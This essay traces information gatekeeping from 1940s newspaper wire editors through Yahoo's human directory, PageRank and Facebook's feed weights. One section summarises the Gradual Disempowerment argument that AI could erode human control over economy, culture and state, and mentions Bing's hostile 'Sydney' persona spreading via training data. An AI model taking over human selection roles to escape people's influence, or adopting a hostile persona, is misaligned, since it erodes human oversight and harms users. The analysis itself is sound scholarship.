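# From editors to search, feeds and AI answers: intermediaries and human control over information

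## Gatekeepers, intermediaries and the gradual disempowerment argument

An information intermediary is any person, firm or system that stands between those who produce information and those who receive it. Examples include newspapers, news agencies, search engines, social media platforms and chatbots that answer questions about the day's events. Nearly all intermediaries have to select material because they hold more than they can pass on or than anyone could read. A gatekeeper is a person or system that decides which items pass along a channel to an audience. A telephone company that connects every call is an intermediary but not a gatekeeper, because it does not choose which calls go through.

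For most of the twentieth century, the gatekeepers of news were people, and researchers studied how their tastes, employers and deadlines affected what they selected. Software now does much of the selecting. It ranks web pages, orders the posts in a feed and, more recently, writes an answer instead of listing links. The question of how much control people have lost, and whether they can get it back, drew wider interest in 2025, when a group of AI researchers argued that humanity might gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing power. Much of the vocabulary for discussing that claim comes from the older research on gatekeepers.

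### From the kitchen to the newsroom

The word "gatekeeper" comes from research on food. In the early summer of 1942, the social psychologist Kurt Lewin and his staff at the State University of Iowa interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town of about 60,000 to find out why families eat what they eat. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), Lewin reasoned that somebody in the family eats most of the food that reaches the table, so he needed to explain how it gets there. Food arrives through channels such as the shop, the garden, home canning and deliveries. Each channel has several steps, and at each step somebody lets the food through or stops it. In all five groups of families, the wife controlled every channel except the garden, and husbands seldom controlled the garden alone. Nobody named the children as controlling any channel, though they had some indirect influence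 because they could refuse food.

*Field Theory in Social Science*, a collection of Lewin's papers, extends the analysis to university admissions, promotion in firms and the passage of a news item through a group. Lewin writes that some gates run on impartial rules, while others are controlled by a gatekeeper, an individual or group with the power to decide between "in" and "out". Changing what gets through a gate of the second kind means identifying the gatekeepers, then influencing or replacing them. Lewin had less to say about gates that run on rules, but a rule that is applied impartially can still reflect the preferences of whoever wrote it.

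David Manning White, who had come to know Lewin at Iowa, applied the idea to newsrooms. He spent the summer of 1947 on the copy desk of a newspaper in Peoria, Illinois, and afterwards began comparing how different papers ran the same agency story. To look more closely, he recruited the wire editor of another Peoria paper, whom he calls "Mr. Gates" in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964). According to Reese and Ballinger's *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (2001), the editor also taught journalism for White at the local university.

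Mr. Gates was in his mid-40s and had been a journalist for about 25 years. He worked at a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000, where he chose the national and international news for the front page and the inside pages where its stories continued. He received copy by wire from three news agencies, the Associated Press, the United Press and the International News Service. Before a story reached him, a reporter, a rewrite man, a bureau chief and the agency's regional editors had each had a chance to drop it.

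From 6 to 13 February 1949, Mr. Gates kept all the copy he rejected in a box beside his desk. At one each morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the box and wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember. This took him one and a half to two hours a night. White estimated that the week's wire copy came to about 12,400 column inches, counting five lines to the inch, but the amounts in his table of copy by subject add up to 11,910. Mr. Gates used 1,297 inches, about a tenth of either total.

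The study focuses mainly on the notes about the other nine-tenths. White sorted these stories into those that Mr. Gates thought unworthy of print and those he passed over when choosing among reports.

| What Mr. Gates wrote on rejected copy | Times |
|---|---|
| No space, or would use if there were space | 640 |
| Waiting for a later or fuller story | 172 |
| Not interesting | 104 |
| Dull or vague writing | 80 |
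| Too far away or too regional | 76 |
| "No good", "slop", "B.S." | 67 |
| Too much on the subject already | 62 |
| Trivial | 55 |
| Never use | 23 |
| Another agency's version preferred, and two single remarks | 22 |
| Propaganda, "too Red", "sour grapes" | 18 |
| Would not use, dislike of suicide stories, bad taste | 14 |

Some of these reasons are highly personal. Mr. Gates rejected one item with the words "He's too Red", and he marked a story about the Townsend Plan, an old-age pension scheme whose merits he doubted, "Never use this". During the week, the agencies were covering the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. Cardinal Stritch, an American prelate, complained that they were not telling readers about the restrictions on American correspondents at the trial. All three agencies carried his criticism of them, but Mr. Gates turned it down three times, twice calling it propaganda.

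White also asked Mr. Gates four questions. He admitted to a few prejudices, against President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer, and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", which he said he did not help "a lot". He preferred human interest stories and stories "slanted to conform to our editorial policies". He thought his readers had average intelligence and varied interests, and deserved news that pleased them as well as news that informed them. White concluded that news selection was highly subjective, and that a community hears as fact only what the newsman, as the representative of his culture, believes to be true.

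The table supports a more modest reading, that the size of the page and the hour at which a story arrived were much of what kept news out of the paper. Of 1,333 reasons, 640 concern space, and only the 55 in the rows for "never use", propaganda and distaste look like outright personal or political vetoes. The space reasons still involve some judgement, because Mr. Gates had filled the page himself earlier in the evening, and a story with a good chance at eight o'clock could be rejected at eleven for lack of room. He was also reconstructing his motives at the end of a shift, for a professor who employed him.

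### What the editor did not control

Mr. Gates worked near the end of the news selection process, choosing from three agencies' often similar accounts of events the agencies had already selected. Reese and Ballinger argue that White exaggerated the gatekeeper's power by studying a wire editor, because the study's design treats him as if he could choose from all the world's events.

For *Across the Desk*, Gieber (1956) visited 16 afternoon dailies in Wisconsin that took only the Associated Press wire. He interviewed each wire editor at length, watched him work, gave him a mock wire file to choose from, and compared what the agency sent with what the paper printed. The papers used 51% of the agency's items on average, with a range of 36.7% to 69.4%. In ten newsrooms the composing room controlled the flow of copy, and the editor's main concern was to keep it supplied. The editors expressed remarkably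 little bias for or against people and parties. They more freely criticised the copy itself, with remarks such as "junk" and "childish", but their opinions generally had no effect on what they chose. However, one editor rejected stories about Democrats, and six others used headlines and placement to favour Republicans. One editor said he did not give a damn for his readers, and two others said they could only guess at what theirs were like.

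Gieber called these wire editors passive and described the Associated Press as "the real selector of telegraph news". He added that "the automaton has not yet taken over the wire desk", although selection there had become mechanical.

If the agency selects the news, the mix of subjects in the papers should resemble the mix on the wire, and several studies found that it does. Whitney and Becker review them in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* (1982). David Gold and Jerry Simmons ranked 13 subjects by their share of the wire and by their share of the space in 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press circuit. The coefficient of concordance was .915, where 1 means identical rankings. Even Mr. Gates, who had three agencies to choose from, followed the wire to a fair degree. The rank correlation between what he received and what he used was .64 in 1949 and .80 when another researcher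 studied him again 17 years later.

Such figures have two possible explanations. The local editors may copy the agency's proportions, or they and the agency's editors may have learned the same idea of what news is. Whitney and Becker designed an experiment to distinguish between the two. In May 1979 they gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, two files of 98 story openings each and asked them to pick 21 from each file. One file had 14 stories on each of seven subjects. The other had roughly the agencies' usual mix, from 5 labour stories to 24 international ones. A panel had rated the stories beforehand so that the two files were about equally newsworthy within each subject.

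The editors' mix of subjects changed with the file they were given, so they were not applying a firm idea of the proper mix. Political stories made up 21.4% of the uneven file and 21.7% of the picks from it, but 14.3% of the even file and 9.7% of the picks from it. Accidents and disasters rose from 7.3% of the picks from the uneven file to 20.7% of the picks from the even one. Across the seven subjects, the correlation between the uneven file and the picks from it was .71, while the picks from the two files were practically unrelated to each other. International news was the one large exception, and the editors took far less of it than the uneven file offered.

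A correlation based on only seven subjects is weak evidence, and choosing cards in an interview is easier than making up a page at night. The match could also arise without imitation, since an editor who judges each story on its own, without thinking about proportions, will tend to reproduce the proportions he receives. Either way, the agencies set the mix of news unless someone at the newspaper deliberately corrects it. Editors had more control over which particular stories to run. An earlier study of six small Michigan dailies, which Whitney and Becker also cite, found that only 8 of 764 agency stories appeared in all six. A local editor could decide which murder story to print, but the agencies had already determined how many he had to choose from.

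### Rule, application, contest, exit

Calling someone a gatekeeper, then, does not tell us how much they control. Four questions help us find out, and they apply to a ranking formula as well as to a human editor. Who sets the *rule* of selection? Who or what handles its *application* to each item? Who can see the result and *contest* it? And who can *exit* by switching to another source without giving up too much?

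The rule Mr. Gates used to select news was unwritten, and nobody could have stated it as a formula. The news agencies determined which stories he could choose from, the publisher's policy influenced his choice, and advertising and page size limited it. Within those constraints, he followed his own taste. He alone applied the rule, reading up to three versions of a story if necessary before deciding.

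People outside the newspaper had little means of contesting White's choices. Readers saw only the tenth that he printed and had no way of knowing about the rest. Cardinal Stritch could not appeal, and probably never heard that White had decided against him. The only checks came from inside the newspaper. In 1947, White was editing the syndicated columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative he could not stand, when his managing editor remarked that Pegler had been running rather short lately. White later told Reese and Ballinger that he pointed to a line that might offend the city's Catholics, and the matter went no further. Though small, the episode had all the parts of a working check, since the managing editor knew what the original looked like, noticed the difference, and could ask White for a reason.

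Exit was easier in 1949 than it later became. The city had two competing newspapers, a radio station and papers coming in from nearby metropolitan areas, though a reader who switched might well meet the same agency copy. Paul Snider repeated White's study with the same editor in 1966, and Spetz (1967), in *På återbesök hos Mr Gates*, a Swedish summary of that work, records what had happened in between. The two rival papers had come under one owner in 1954. Mr. Gates, now 63, received one agency's wire in place of three: 1,971 column inches in five days, of which he used 631, or 32%. He could no longer pick the best-written account of an event, because he had only one. Choice had narrowed for the reader and for the editor too, and no machine had replaced anybody. (Which papers could take the Associated Press wire in the first place had long depended on that agency's membership rules.)

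### The argument that people could lose influence gradually

A human gatekeeper may have prejudices, as Mr. Gates admitted he did, or be rushed and only vaguely aware of his readers, as most of Gieber's editors were. But he belongs to the community he selects for, he can be embarrassed, and nothing gets into the newspaper unless he or someone like him does the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which circulated in January, examines how much this dependence on people matters, in news and far beyond it. It describes a risk from AI that involves no sudden leap in capability and no plot by machines. A version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

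They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to whole societies as well as to AI models. The argument, to which there are serious objections, rests on six claims:

1. People take part in large systems, such as governments and economies, which shape their common future. At present these systems serve people fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
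2. Two things keep them aligned: explicit human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
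5. The systems depend on one another, so that misalignment in one can aggravate it in the rest. Money can buy policy, for instance, and policy can make money.
6. If misalignment grows in several systems together, people will probably end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could not keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit alignment between institutions and human interests. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts, strikes and regulation. Implicit alignment arises without anyone aiming for it, because institutions cannot run without people. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and human soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue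 and need less cooperation from their citizens, as partly showing what happens when this dependence weakens. They also note that wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century and that household spending is around 70%, so people do most of the producing and most of the buying. They think implicit alignment may matter more than explicit alignment, and that it is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence".

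"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than before, while their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows rapidly and elections still take place, but they no longer settle the most important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms in a society that is rich by its own measures, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could occur without anyone intending it, because firms and states that keep people involved in decisions may lose to rivals that do not, which gives each of them a reason to hand a little more control to AI.

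Culture is the part of the argument closest to gatekeeping. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, as genes do. Some spread because they benefit the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Both kinds have needed people to remember, repeat and teach them. Useful ideas therefore tended to do well because the people who held them did well. Ideas could only become so harmful, because a community ruined by its own beliefs would lose out to others and its beliefs would disappear with it. They think this was never a good safeguard, but it did not depend on anyone's wisdom or goodwill.

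Kulveit and colleagues argue that printing presses, cameras and web analytics changed how culture spreads but still needed people to spread it, whereas AI could in time take over every role that human thought plays in the process. Once AI systems write, select and pass on cultural material, the variants that do best may be those that AI systems easily understand and transmit. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues think Sydney did little harm, but it interests them because the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

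In the gradual disempowerment argument, people would increasingly encounter culture through AI intermediaries that "curate, interpret, and personalize content", and would rely on AI for news and analysis. Human creators might come to write for AI readers, somewhat as they already cater to recommendation algorithms on social media. The authors think those algorithms and constant A/B testing have already made content more addictive, and that stronger AI could search for human weaknesses far more thoroughly. Opting out could also become difficult, because people might be able to reach some parts of culture only through an AI system, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the courts. The authors consider such a culture "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they object that people would be far less able to steer it.

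They describe delegation in the economy as small so far, with algorithms recommending products, trading and managing logistics while individual people still make most decisions. To find out whether this is changing, they propose several measures, including the shares of widely consumed content made by people and by AI. In a list of research needs, they also call for "historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions", but they leave that work to others. The selection of information is an obvious place to begin. People like Mr. Gates once did it by hand, and software began to take it over well before language models could write a news summary, so people's absence from this work can be observed, at least in part.

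## Yahoo's human directory and its replacement by Google's ranking

Human editors compiled the web's first popular guide. Jerry Yang and David Filo, graduate students at Stanford University, started it in 1994 as "Jerry and David's Guide to the World Wide Web" and soon renamed it Yahoo. It was a directory that listed websites by subject, with short descriptions of many of them. Someone looking for a chess club could browse the categories or search the listings for a word. Competitors such as AltaVista, Excite and Infoseek relied on crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy the text they find, so that users could search the pages themselves.

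At first Yahoo's directory gave better results than the crawlers. The journalist Danny Sullivan recalls in Search Engine Land's *Once The Most Powerful Person In Search, Srinija Srinivasan Leaves Yahoo* that the crawlers kept collecting more pages but got no better at ranking the good ones first. In 1999, for the first time, more search services used human-made listings than crawlers, and Sullivan told a reporter that the directories had won. About three years later Yahoo was showing Google's results ahead of its own.

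### How the surfers worked

Nearly every listing began with a submission from whoever had built the site. According to Yahoo's *Form 10-K* (1997), the company's annual report for 1996, employees known as "surfers" reviewed the submissions and assigned them to categories. They could add a brief comment, and they gave a special symbol to sites they thought outstanding. People decided which sites to include, though software regularly checked the listed sites and removed those that had disappeared. At the end of 1996, 44 of Yahoo's 155 employees were surfers, and the directory held more than 500,000 listings under 14 main headings.

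Srinija Srinivasan, Yahoo's fifth employee, designed the directory's classification. She had come from the Cyc Project, a ten-year attempt to build a database of human common sense. She wanted headings in ordinary words that people were likely to search for, and her staff consulted dictionaries and specialists when they were unsure. She did not regard the result as neutral. The notice for her talk in Stanford University's *Untangling the Web* seminar included the question of how far a directory can be objective "when the mere act of classification is inherently editorial".

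Many of the surfers had worked in bookshops and libraries, and they argued at length over how to classify sites. A former surfer who interviewed old colleagues for KQED's *The Way We Were* (2014) remembers debates over whether to call opponents of abortion "pro-life" or "anti-abortion", and whether a country was Burma or Myanmar. These debates made sense because a heading could stand for years and applied to every site filed beneath it, whereas Mr. Gates, the wire editor in White's study, made his choices alone and for one morning's paper.

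Christian du Lac, who worked as a Yahoo surfer from 1999 to 2004, told KQED that site owners begged him for a listing because they thought it would decide whether their company succeeded. They may have exaggerated its importance, but Yahoo's pages drew about 20 million views a day in December 1996 and about 65 million a day in December 1997.

### Delays, complaints and talk of regulation

From about 1996 to 1999, new sites waited a long time to be listed in Yahoo's directory, according to Sullivan in Search Engine Land's *The Yahoo Directory* (2014). Some submitters received neither a listing nor an explanation. In August 1997, Sullivan was getting so many complaints that he set up a survey to measure the delays. He later published a special report based on the experiences of more than 150 submitters.

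Yahoo's editors could also make a listing worse. Yahoo's own search covered the directory's entries, not the full text of the sites, so an editor who dropped an important word from a description could prevent people who searched for that word from finding the site. Sullivan (1998), in his newsletter *The Search Engine Report*, quotes a consultant whose client, Swiss Army Brands, had received an irrelevant description quite unlike the one she had submitted. Another client's entry contained a typing error that a Yahoo editor had apparently introduced, and she wrote that "they didn't care".

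The same newsletter summarises a discussion among advertisers under the title "Can we live without Yahoo?" Some had got in without difficulty. Others suspected that press releases helped, because an editor was more likely to list a site that was already well known. One participant argued that Yahoo owed every site a place, since the public had built the directory by submitting its contents. A few people went further and said that Yahoo was so important a "gateway" that the government should regulate it. (Much of this record comes from Sullivan, whose readers were mostly people trying to get sites listed. What ordinary users thought of the omissions is harder to establish, since a user could hardly miss a site he had never heard of.)

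Yahoo did hire more surfers, the staff who reviewed and categorized sites. Yahoo's *Form 10-K* (1998) reports 80 of them at the end of 1997, nearly double the number a year earlier, and over 750,000 listings, about 50% more. If the average staff that year was 62, each surfer added some 4,000 sites net of removals, or about 16 every working day. That is a respectable pace for someone who has to examine, judge, describe and categorize each site. Late in 1997, AltaVista enlarged its index from 30 million pages to 100 million, though this total is not directly comparable with Yahoo's because a site may contain many pages. Roughly speaking, AltaVista needed more machines to grow, while Yahoo needed more people who could agree with one another about categories.

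Steve Berlin, Yahoo's first full-time surfer, told KQED that "more was falling through the cracks" than was getting into the directory, and that no number of staff would have fixed this.

### The volunteers

One answer was to replace paid editors with a larger number of volunteers. Rich Skrenta and Bob Truel, two engineers at Sun Microsystems, opened a volunteer directory called GnuHoo on 5 June 1998. Information Today reports that within two weeks they claimed to have more than 200 editors and 27,000 listed sites. Netscape bought the project that autumn, and AOL then bought Netscape. The directory became the Open Directory Project, or DMOZ, and gave its data away, so even Google ran a copy for some years.

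DMOZ probably overtook Yahoo's directory in size in 2000 and had four million listings by the end of 2003. Its volunteers therefore relieved much of the labour shortage, at least for a time. But site owners accused editors of favouring their own sites and keeping competitors out, which Yahoo's salaried staff had less reason to do. In 2003 DMOZ opened a public system for reporting abuse. Senior editors used a private forum to discuss whether to expel a colleague, without telling the person concerned.

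The directory could not survive on size alone, because even one listing four million sites stored only a short description of each. Nobody had read most of the web's pages, let alone compared them. Comparing them required a way to judge pages without a person reading each one.

### Ranking pages by their links

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, also graduate students at Stanford, published such a method, called PageRank, in 1998, the year they founded Google. Its premise is that people who make web pages link to other pages they consider worth visiting, so a program can gather many human judgements by collecting links. A page scores highly if many pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more.

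This sounds circular, but the arithmetic is manageable. Let N be the number of pages, d a "damping factor" usually set at 0.85, and L(q) the number of links on page q. Then the score of page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × [the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over every page q that links to p]

Each page passes on 85% of its score (the damping factor, d), divided equally among the pages it links to. All pages share the remaining 15% equally, so even a page without incoming links has a small score. (Brin and Page's paper has 1 − d as the first term, without dividing by the number of pages, N, which multiplies all the scores by N but doesn't change their order.) A page's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend on it in the long run if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a page chosen at random.

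Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d = 0.85, the formula gives

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(A)/2 + PR(B)]

A computer gives every page the same starting score, puts those scores into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones, and repeats the calculation with the new scores until they stop changing.

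| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.199 | 0.406 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C comes first because it has two incoming links. A and B have one each, so counting links would leave them tied, but A scores almost twice as much as B. A's link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A, while B gets only half of the score that A passes on.

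A page's PageRank score is the same whatever the user searches for. Google first found pages that matched the search words, based on their own text and the text of links pointing to them. It then ranked those pages by combining how well each one matched with its PageRank score.

Yahoo's directory and Google's ranking both relied on human judgement, so it is slightly misleading to describe the change as one from human to machine judgement. A Yahoo listing depended on one employee's opinion of a site, while PageRank combined the decisions of everyone who had made a link. This was a far larger group, though it excluded people who only read the web. At first, the people who made links did not know they were influencing rankings. Once they knew, some began to create links purely to raise a page's score, which made links less reliable as evidence of what anyone thought worth reading.

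People have never stopped shaping search results. Google's engineers choose which signals the ranking uses and how much weight each gets, and PageRank is now one signal among many. The company pays thousands of contractors, called quality raters, to assess sample results against written guidelines. Their ratings do not move individual pages, but help the engineers decide whether a proposed change would improve the ranking. Employees can also impose a "manual action" on a site that breaks the spam rules, which lowers its pages in the results or removes them. Only these manual actions resemble the work of Yahoo's surfers, who judged sites one at a time, because most of the people involved at Google judge the ranking rules instead.

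### Yahoo puts its directory second

Yahoo had always needed a crawler for searches that its directory could not answer. Open Text supplied the first, followed by AltaVista in 1996, Inktomi in 1998 and Google in 2000. In 2002 Yahoo made Google's results its main listings instead of a backup to the directory, with links to directory categories beside them where those seemed useful.

Sullivan, writing in Search Engine Land, gives two reasons for Google's success. Yahoo's directory was like a library's card catalogue, with about 25 words on each book, while Google let people search every page of every book. Earlier crawlers had offered that too, but their users had to pick through a lot of rubbish. Google was comprehensive and still put good results at the top.

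The former surfer writing for KQED adds a commercial reason. Every directory listing sent people away from Yahoo, and the managers preferred to fill the home page with Yahoo Finance, Yahoo Sports and other Yahoo products. This probably explains why the directory became so hard to find, but not why Google's results replaced it in search, since those results sent people away just as quickly. Berlin, who had reason to defend the directory, said it was "basically redundant" once Google appeared.

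Yahoo announced in September 2014 that it would close its directory, in a short paragraph at the end of a post about other products, and shut it at the end of that year. DMOZ later announced on its home page that it would close on 14 March 2017. In *RIP DMOZ*, Sullivan (2017) called this the end of a time when humans rather than machines tried to organise the web. DMOZ went offline three days late, and some of its editors carried on with a successor called Curlie.

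### What a higher position is worth

Yahoo's surfers decided whether to list a site. Listings within a category were mostly alphabetical, so a company could improve its position by choosing a name that began with A. A search engine includes nearly every site and influences what people see through the order of its results, because few people look far down the list. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski cite a study of millions of Yahoo searches in which about 10,000 websites received some 80% of the clicks.

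This might only mean that the ranking puts the best pages first. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, researchers have to reorder the results. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues gave American college students ten search tasks and tracked their eye movements. One group saw Google's ten results in the usual order, a second saw the first two swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the text beneath them was less relevant to the task. Those who received the worse lists studied them more carefully but still succeeded less often.

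In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in April 2016 with new tasks and 25 students at a German university. The page that Google had ranked first got fewer clicks when it appeared lower in the results, but it remained the most popular choice even at the bottom.

| Order shown | Position of Google's top result | Its share of first clicks | Average time on the results page |
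|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1st | about 80% | 16.5 seconds |
| First two swapped | 2nd | about 55% | 23.4 seconds |
| Reversed | 10th | about 50% | 37.6 seconds |

In a statistical comparison, Schultheiß and colleagues found that a result's position affected where the students looked more than its relevance did, but relevance had much more effect on what they clicked. They concluded that the students noticed the ranking but did not simply follow it, which is a weaker form of trust than the American study had found.

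This evidence has limits. Each group had only about eight students, most of them taking subjects related to library and information studies, and some may have had lessons in searching the web. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves after finishing each task, whereas the earlier study had used outside judges. Schultheiß and colleagues regard this as an improvement because relevance depends on the person searching. But students may rate a result highly because they have just clicked on it and found the answer there, which would make relevance look more influential than it was.

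The effect of ranking also depends on the kind of search. In Guan and Cutrell's *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (2007), people looking for a particular site could often recognise it from its listing, but those looking for a piece of information tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant, and did much worse when the right page was ranked lower.

Because laboratory tasks are artificial and participants know they are being watched, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested people's everyday searches in *An engine not a camera*. They wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged Google's and Bing's results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. The extension chose a random arrangement for each search and kept it if the user repeated the search. It recorded the position of each click but not the search words or the sites visited.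 Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unreliable data and each participant's first four days. Nearly 99% came from Google.

Google's first result received a click in 43% of cases when it stayed in its usual place, 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and about 16% when the extension moved it to third place. Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average. But Google's first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when moved there, so the volunteers were responding to quality as well as position.

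Advertisements and shopping boxes made the effect larger. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, adding the advertisements and boxes and moving the first result down one place together cut that result's clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain than the others because such searches made up only 3.2% of the data. The finding is relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its results, often by several places, while displaying its own service in prominent boxes.

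Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measure what they call "performative power", the extent to which a platform can change what people do by changing its own algorithm. They treat their numbers as a lower bound, because Google could make much larger changes than swapping two results. The bound is less certain over a longer period. The volunteers trusted Google's first result partly because it is usually good, and they might stop if the company kept putting poor pages there. The Commission had met this problem in its own experiment on Bing, which it had to abandon after a week because the rearranged results had become noticeably worse. The researchers also knew the volunteers or had contacted them directly, and their experiment ended before AI answers began to appear above many of Google's results.

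Glick, Seabright and colleagues find that a high position in search results matters mainly because it lends a site the search engine's reputation, so that users trust an unfamiliar site because Google has put it first. Competition for scarce attention has a smaller effect. Starting at the top is convenient, and a person who does so may find something adequate and stop.

This evidence doesn't show what people believed after they clicked. A click shows that someone thought a page worth opening, based on its title, a line or two of text and its place in the list. They may then have disagreed with the page or closed it at once, while someone who clicked nothing may have believed an answer they read in the snippet. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2005) compared clicks with eye movements and with people's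 judgements of relevance, and found clicks "informative but biased". Clicks are poor evidence of a page's absolute relevance, but better evidence of how it compares with other results. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks on the third has probably judged it better than those two.

Surveys can ask people what they believe, but a general opinion of search engines may not predict how someone treats a particular result. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet Users Are Very Happy With Their Experiences Searching The Internet* (2005) found that 68% of American searchers called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information, while 19% did not trust them to be. Search engines also use clicks to adjust their rankings, so when people click a page because it is at the top, those clicks may count as further evidence that it belongs there.

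### Who set the rule, and who could object or leave

The directory's *rule* was Srinivasan's classification together with the surfers' sense of what deserved a place. Search Engine Watch's *The Search Engine Report* (1997) said listings had become like a newspaper's editorial content, which advertisers were not supposed to influence, but companies could buy space around them. In July 1997 Amazon arranged for Yahoo and Excite to show links to its books when people searched for one. In ranked search, a company's engineers set the rule. Brin and Page published their formula, but Google keeps most details of its current ranking secret, partly because site owners would exploit them.

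The difference is much greater in how the rule is applied. A person at Yahoo looked at each site before it entered the directory. Google's software scores billions of pages, and usually nobody at the company has seen a given page or knows that its position has changed.

A site owner who wanted to contest a decision by Yahoo could see that his site was missing or wrongly described, and someone at Yahoo could correct it, but he had no right to a reply. Connections helped, since Jerry Yang had given a small mailing list of marketers a code, "(yahoo)", that sped up the processing of their submissions. Google offers more than Yahoo did when it imposes a manual action, because it notifies the site's owner, who can ask for a review. But when a change in the formula moves a site from first place to fifth, the site loses much of its traffic and the owner has nothing to appeal, because nobody made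 a decision about that site. Price-comparison services did win their argument about ranking, but they needed the European Commission to make it for them, and the Court of Justice did not settle the case until 2024.

*Exit* was easy for users of the directory, who could type in another address. Yahoo told its investors in 1997 that there were no substantial barriers to entry in its markets, though it added that a single supplier might come to dominate some of them. Users of ranked search could in principle leave just as easily, but 44% of the searchers in the 2005 survey regularly used one search engine, and another 48% used two or three. Site owners could not practically leave, because they had to be wherever people were searching.

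Companies, not users, caused the largest shift away from Google's ranking in those years. According to Internet News' *Search Industry Gains Clout* (2004), Google's share of American searches fell from 79% in January 2004 to 44% by the end of the year, as Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN introduced their own search technology. A person who searched at Yahoo throughout had gone from the surfers' judgement to Google's formula and then to Yahoo's, without choosing any of them. Whoever controls the page or browser where people start can make that choice for them, which is why later choice screens and court remedies focus on the default.

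## Facebook's feed and the dismissal of its Trending editors

People have to type a query into a search engine, but on Facebook they only have to open the app. Software then creates a separate feed for each user, a continuous list of posts that it selects and orders from everything posted by their friends, their groups and the pages they follow. Twitter, now called X, put the newest posts first until 2016, when it too began ranking them.

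From 2014 to 2018 Facebook also ran Trending, a short list of news topics beside the feed. Software proposed the topics, and for most of the first two years a small team of editors decided which to publish. Facebook dismissed the editors in August 2016, three months after former members accused the team of political bias. The dismissal is a rare case of a company removing its human gatekeepers on a known date and for publicly stated reasons.

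### How the feed orders posts

Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes its ranking as a series of steps. The software gathers every new or newly active post from the user's friends, pages and groups, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. It then uses thousands of signals, such as the user's past likes and comments, to predict how the user will respond to each post. It turns these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In simplified form,

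score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted chance of a particular reaction and each w is the number of points that reaction is worth. A model learns the p's from what users have done before, but people at the company choose the w's.

Some of Facebook's weights became public in 2021, when lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the US Congress. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reports the weights for "meaningful social interactions", a metric Facebook introduced in early 2018.

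| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. It could then adjust the total for how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

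Suppose a user could see either a cousin's holiday photo or a friend's link to an article about a political row. The chances below are invented, but the points follow Facebook's weights.

| Predicted reaction | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Article: chance | Article: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji ("love" for the photo, "angry" for the article) | 8% | 0.40 | 18% | 0.90 |
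| Plain reshare | 1% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Significant comment | 3% | 0.90 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | 1.75 | | 2.40 |

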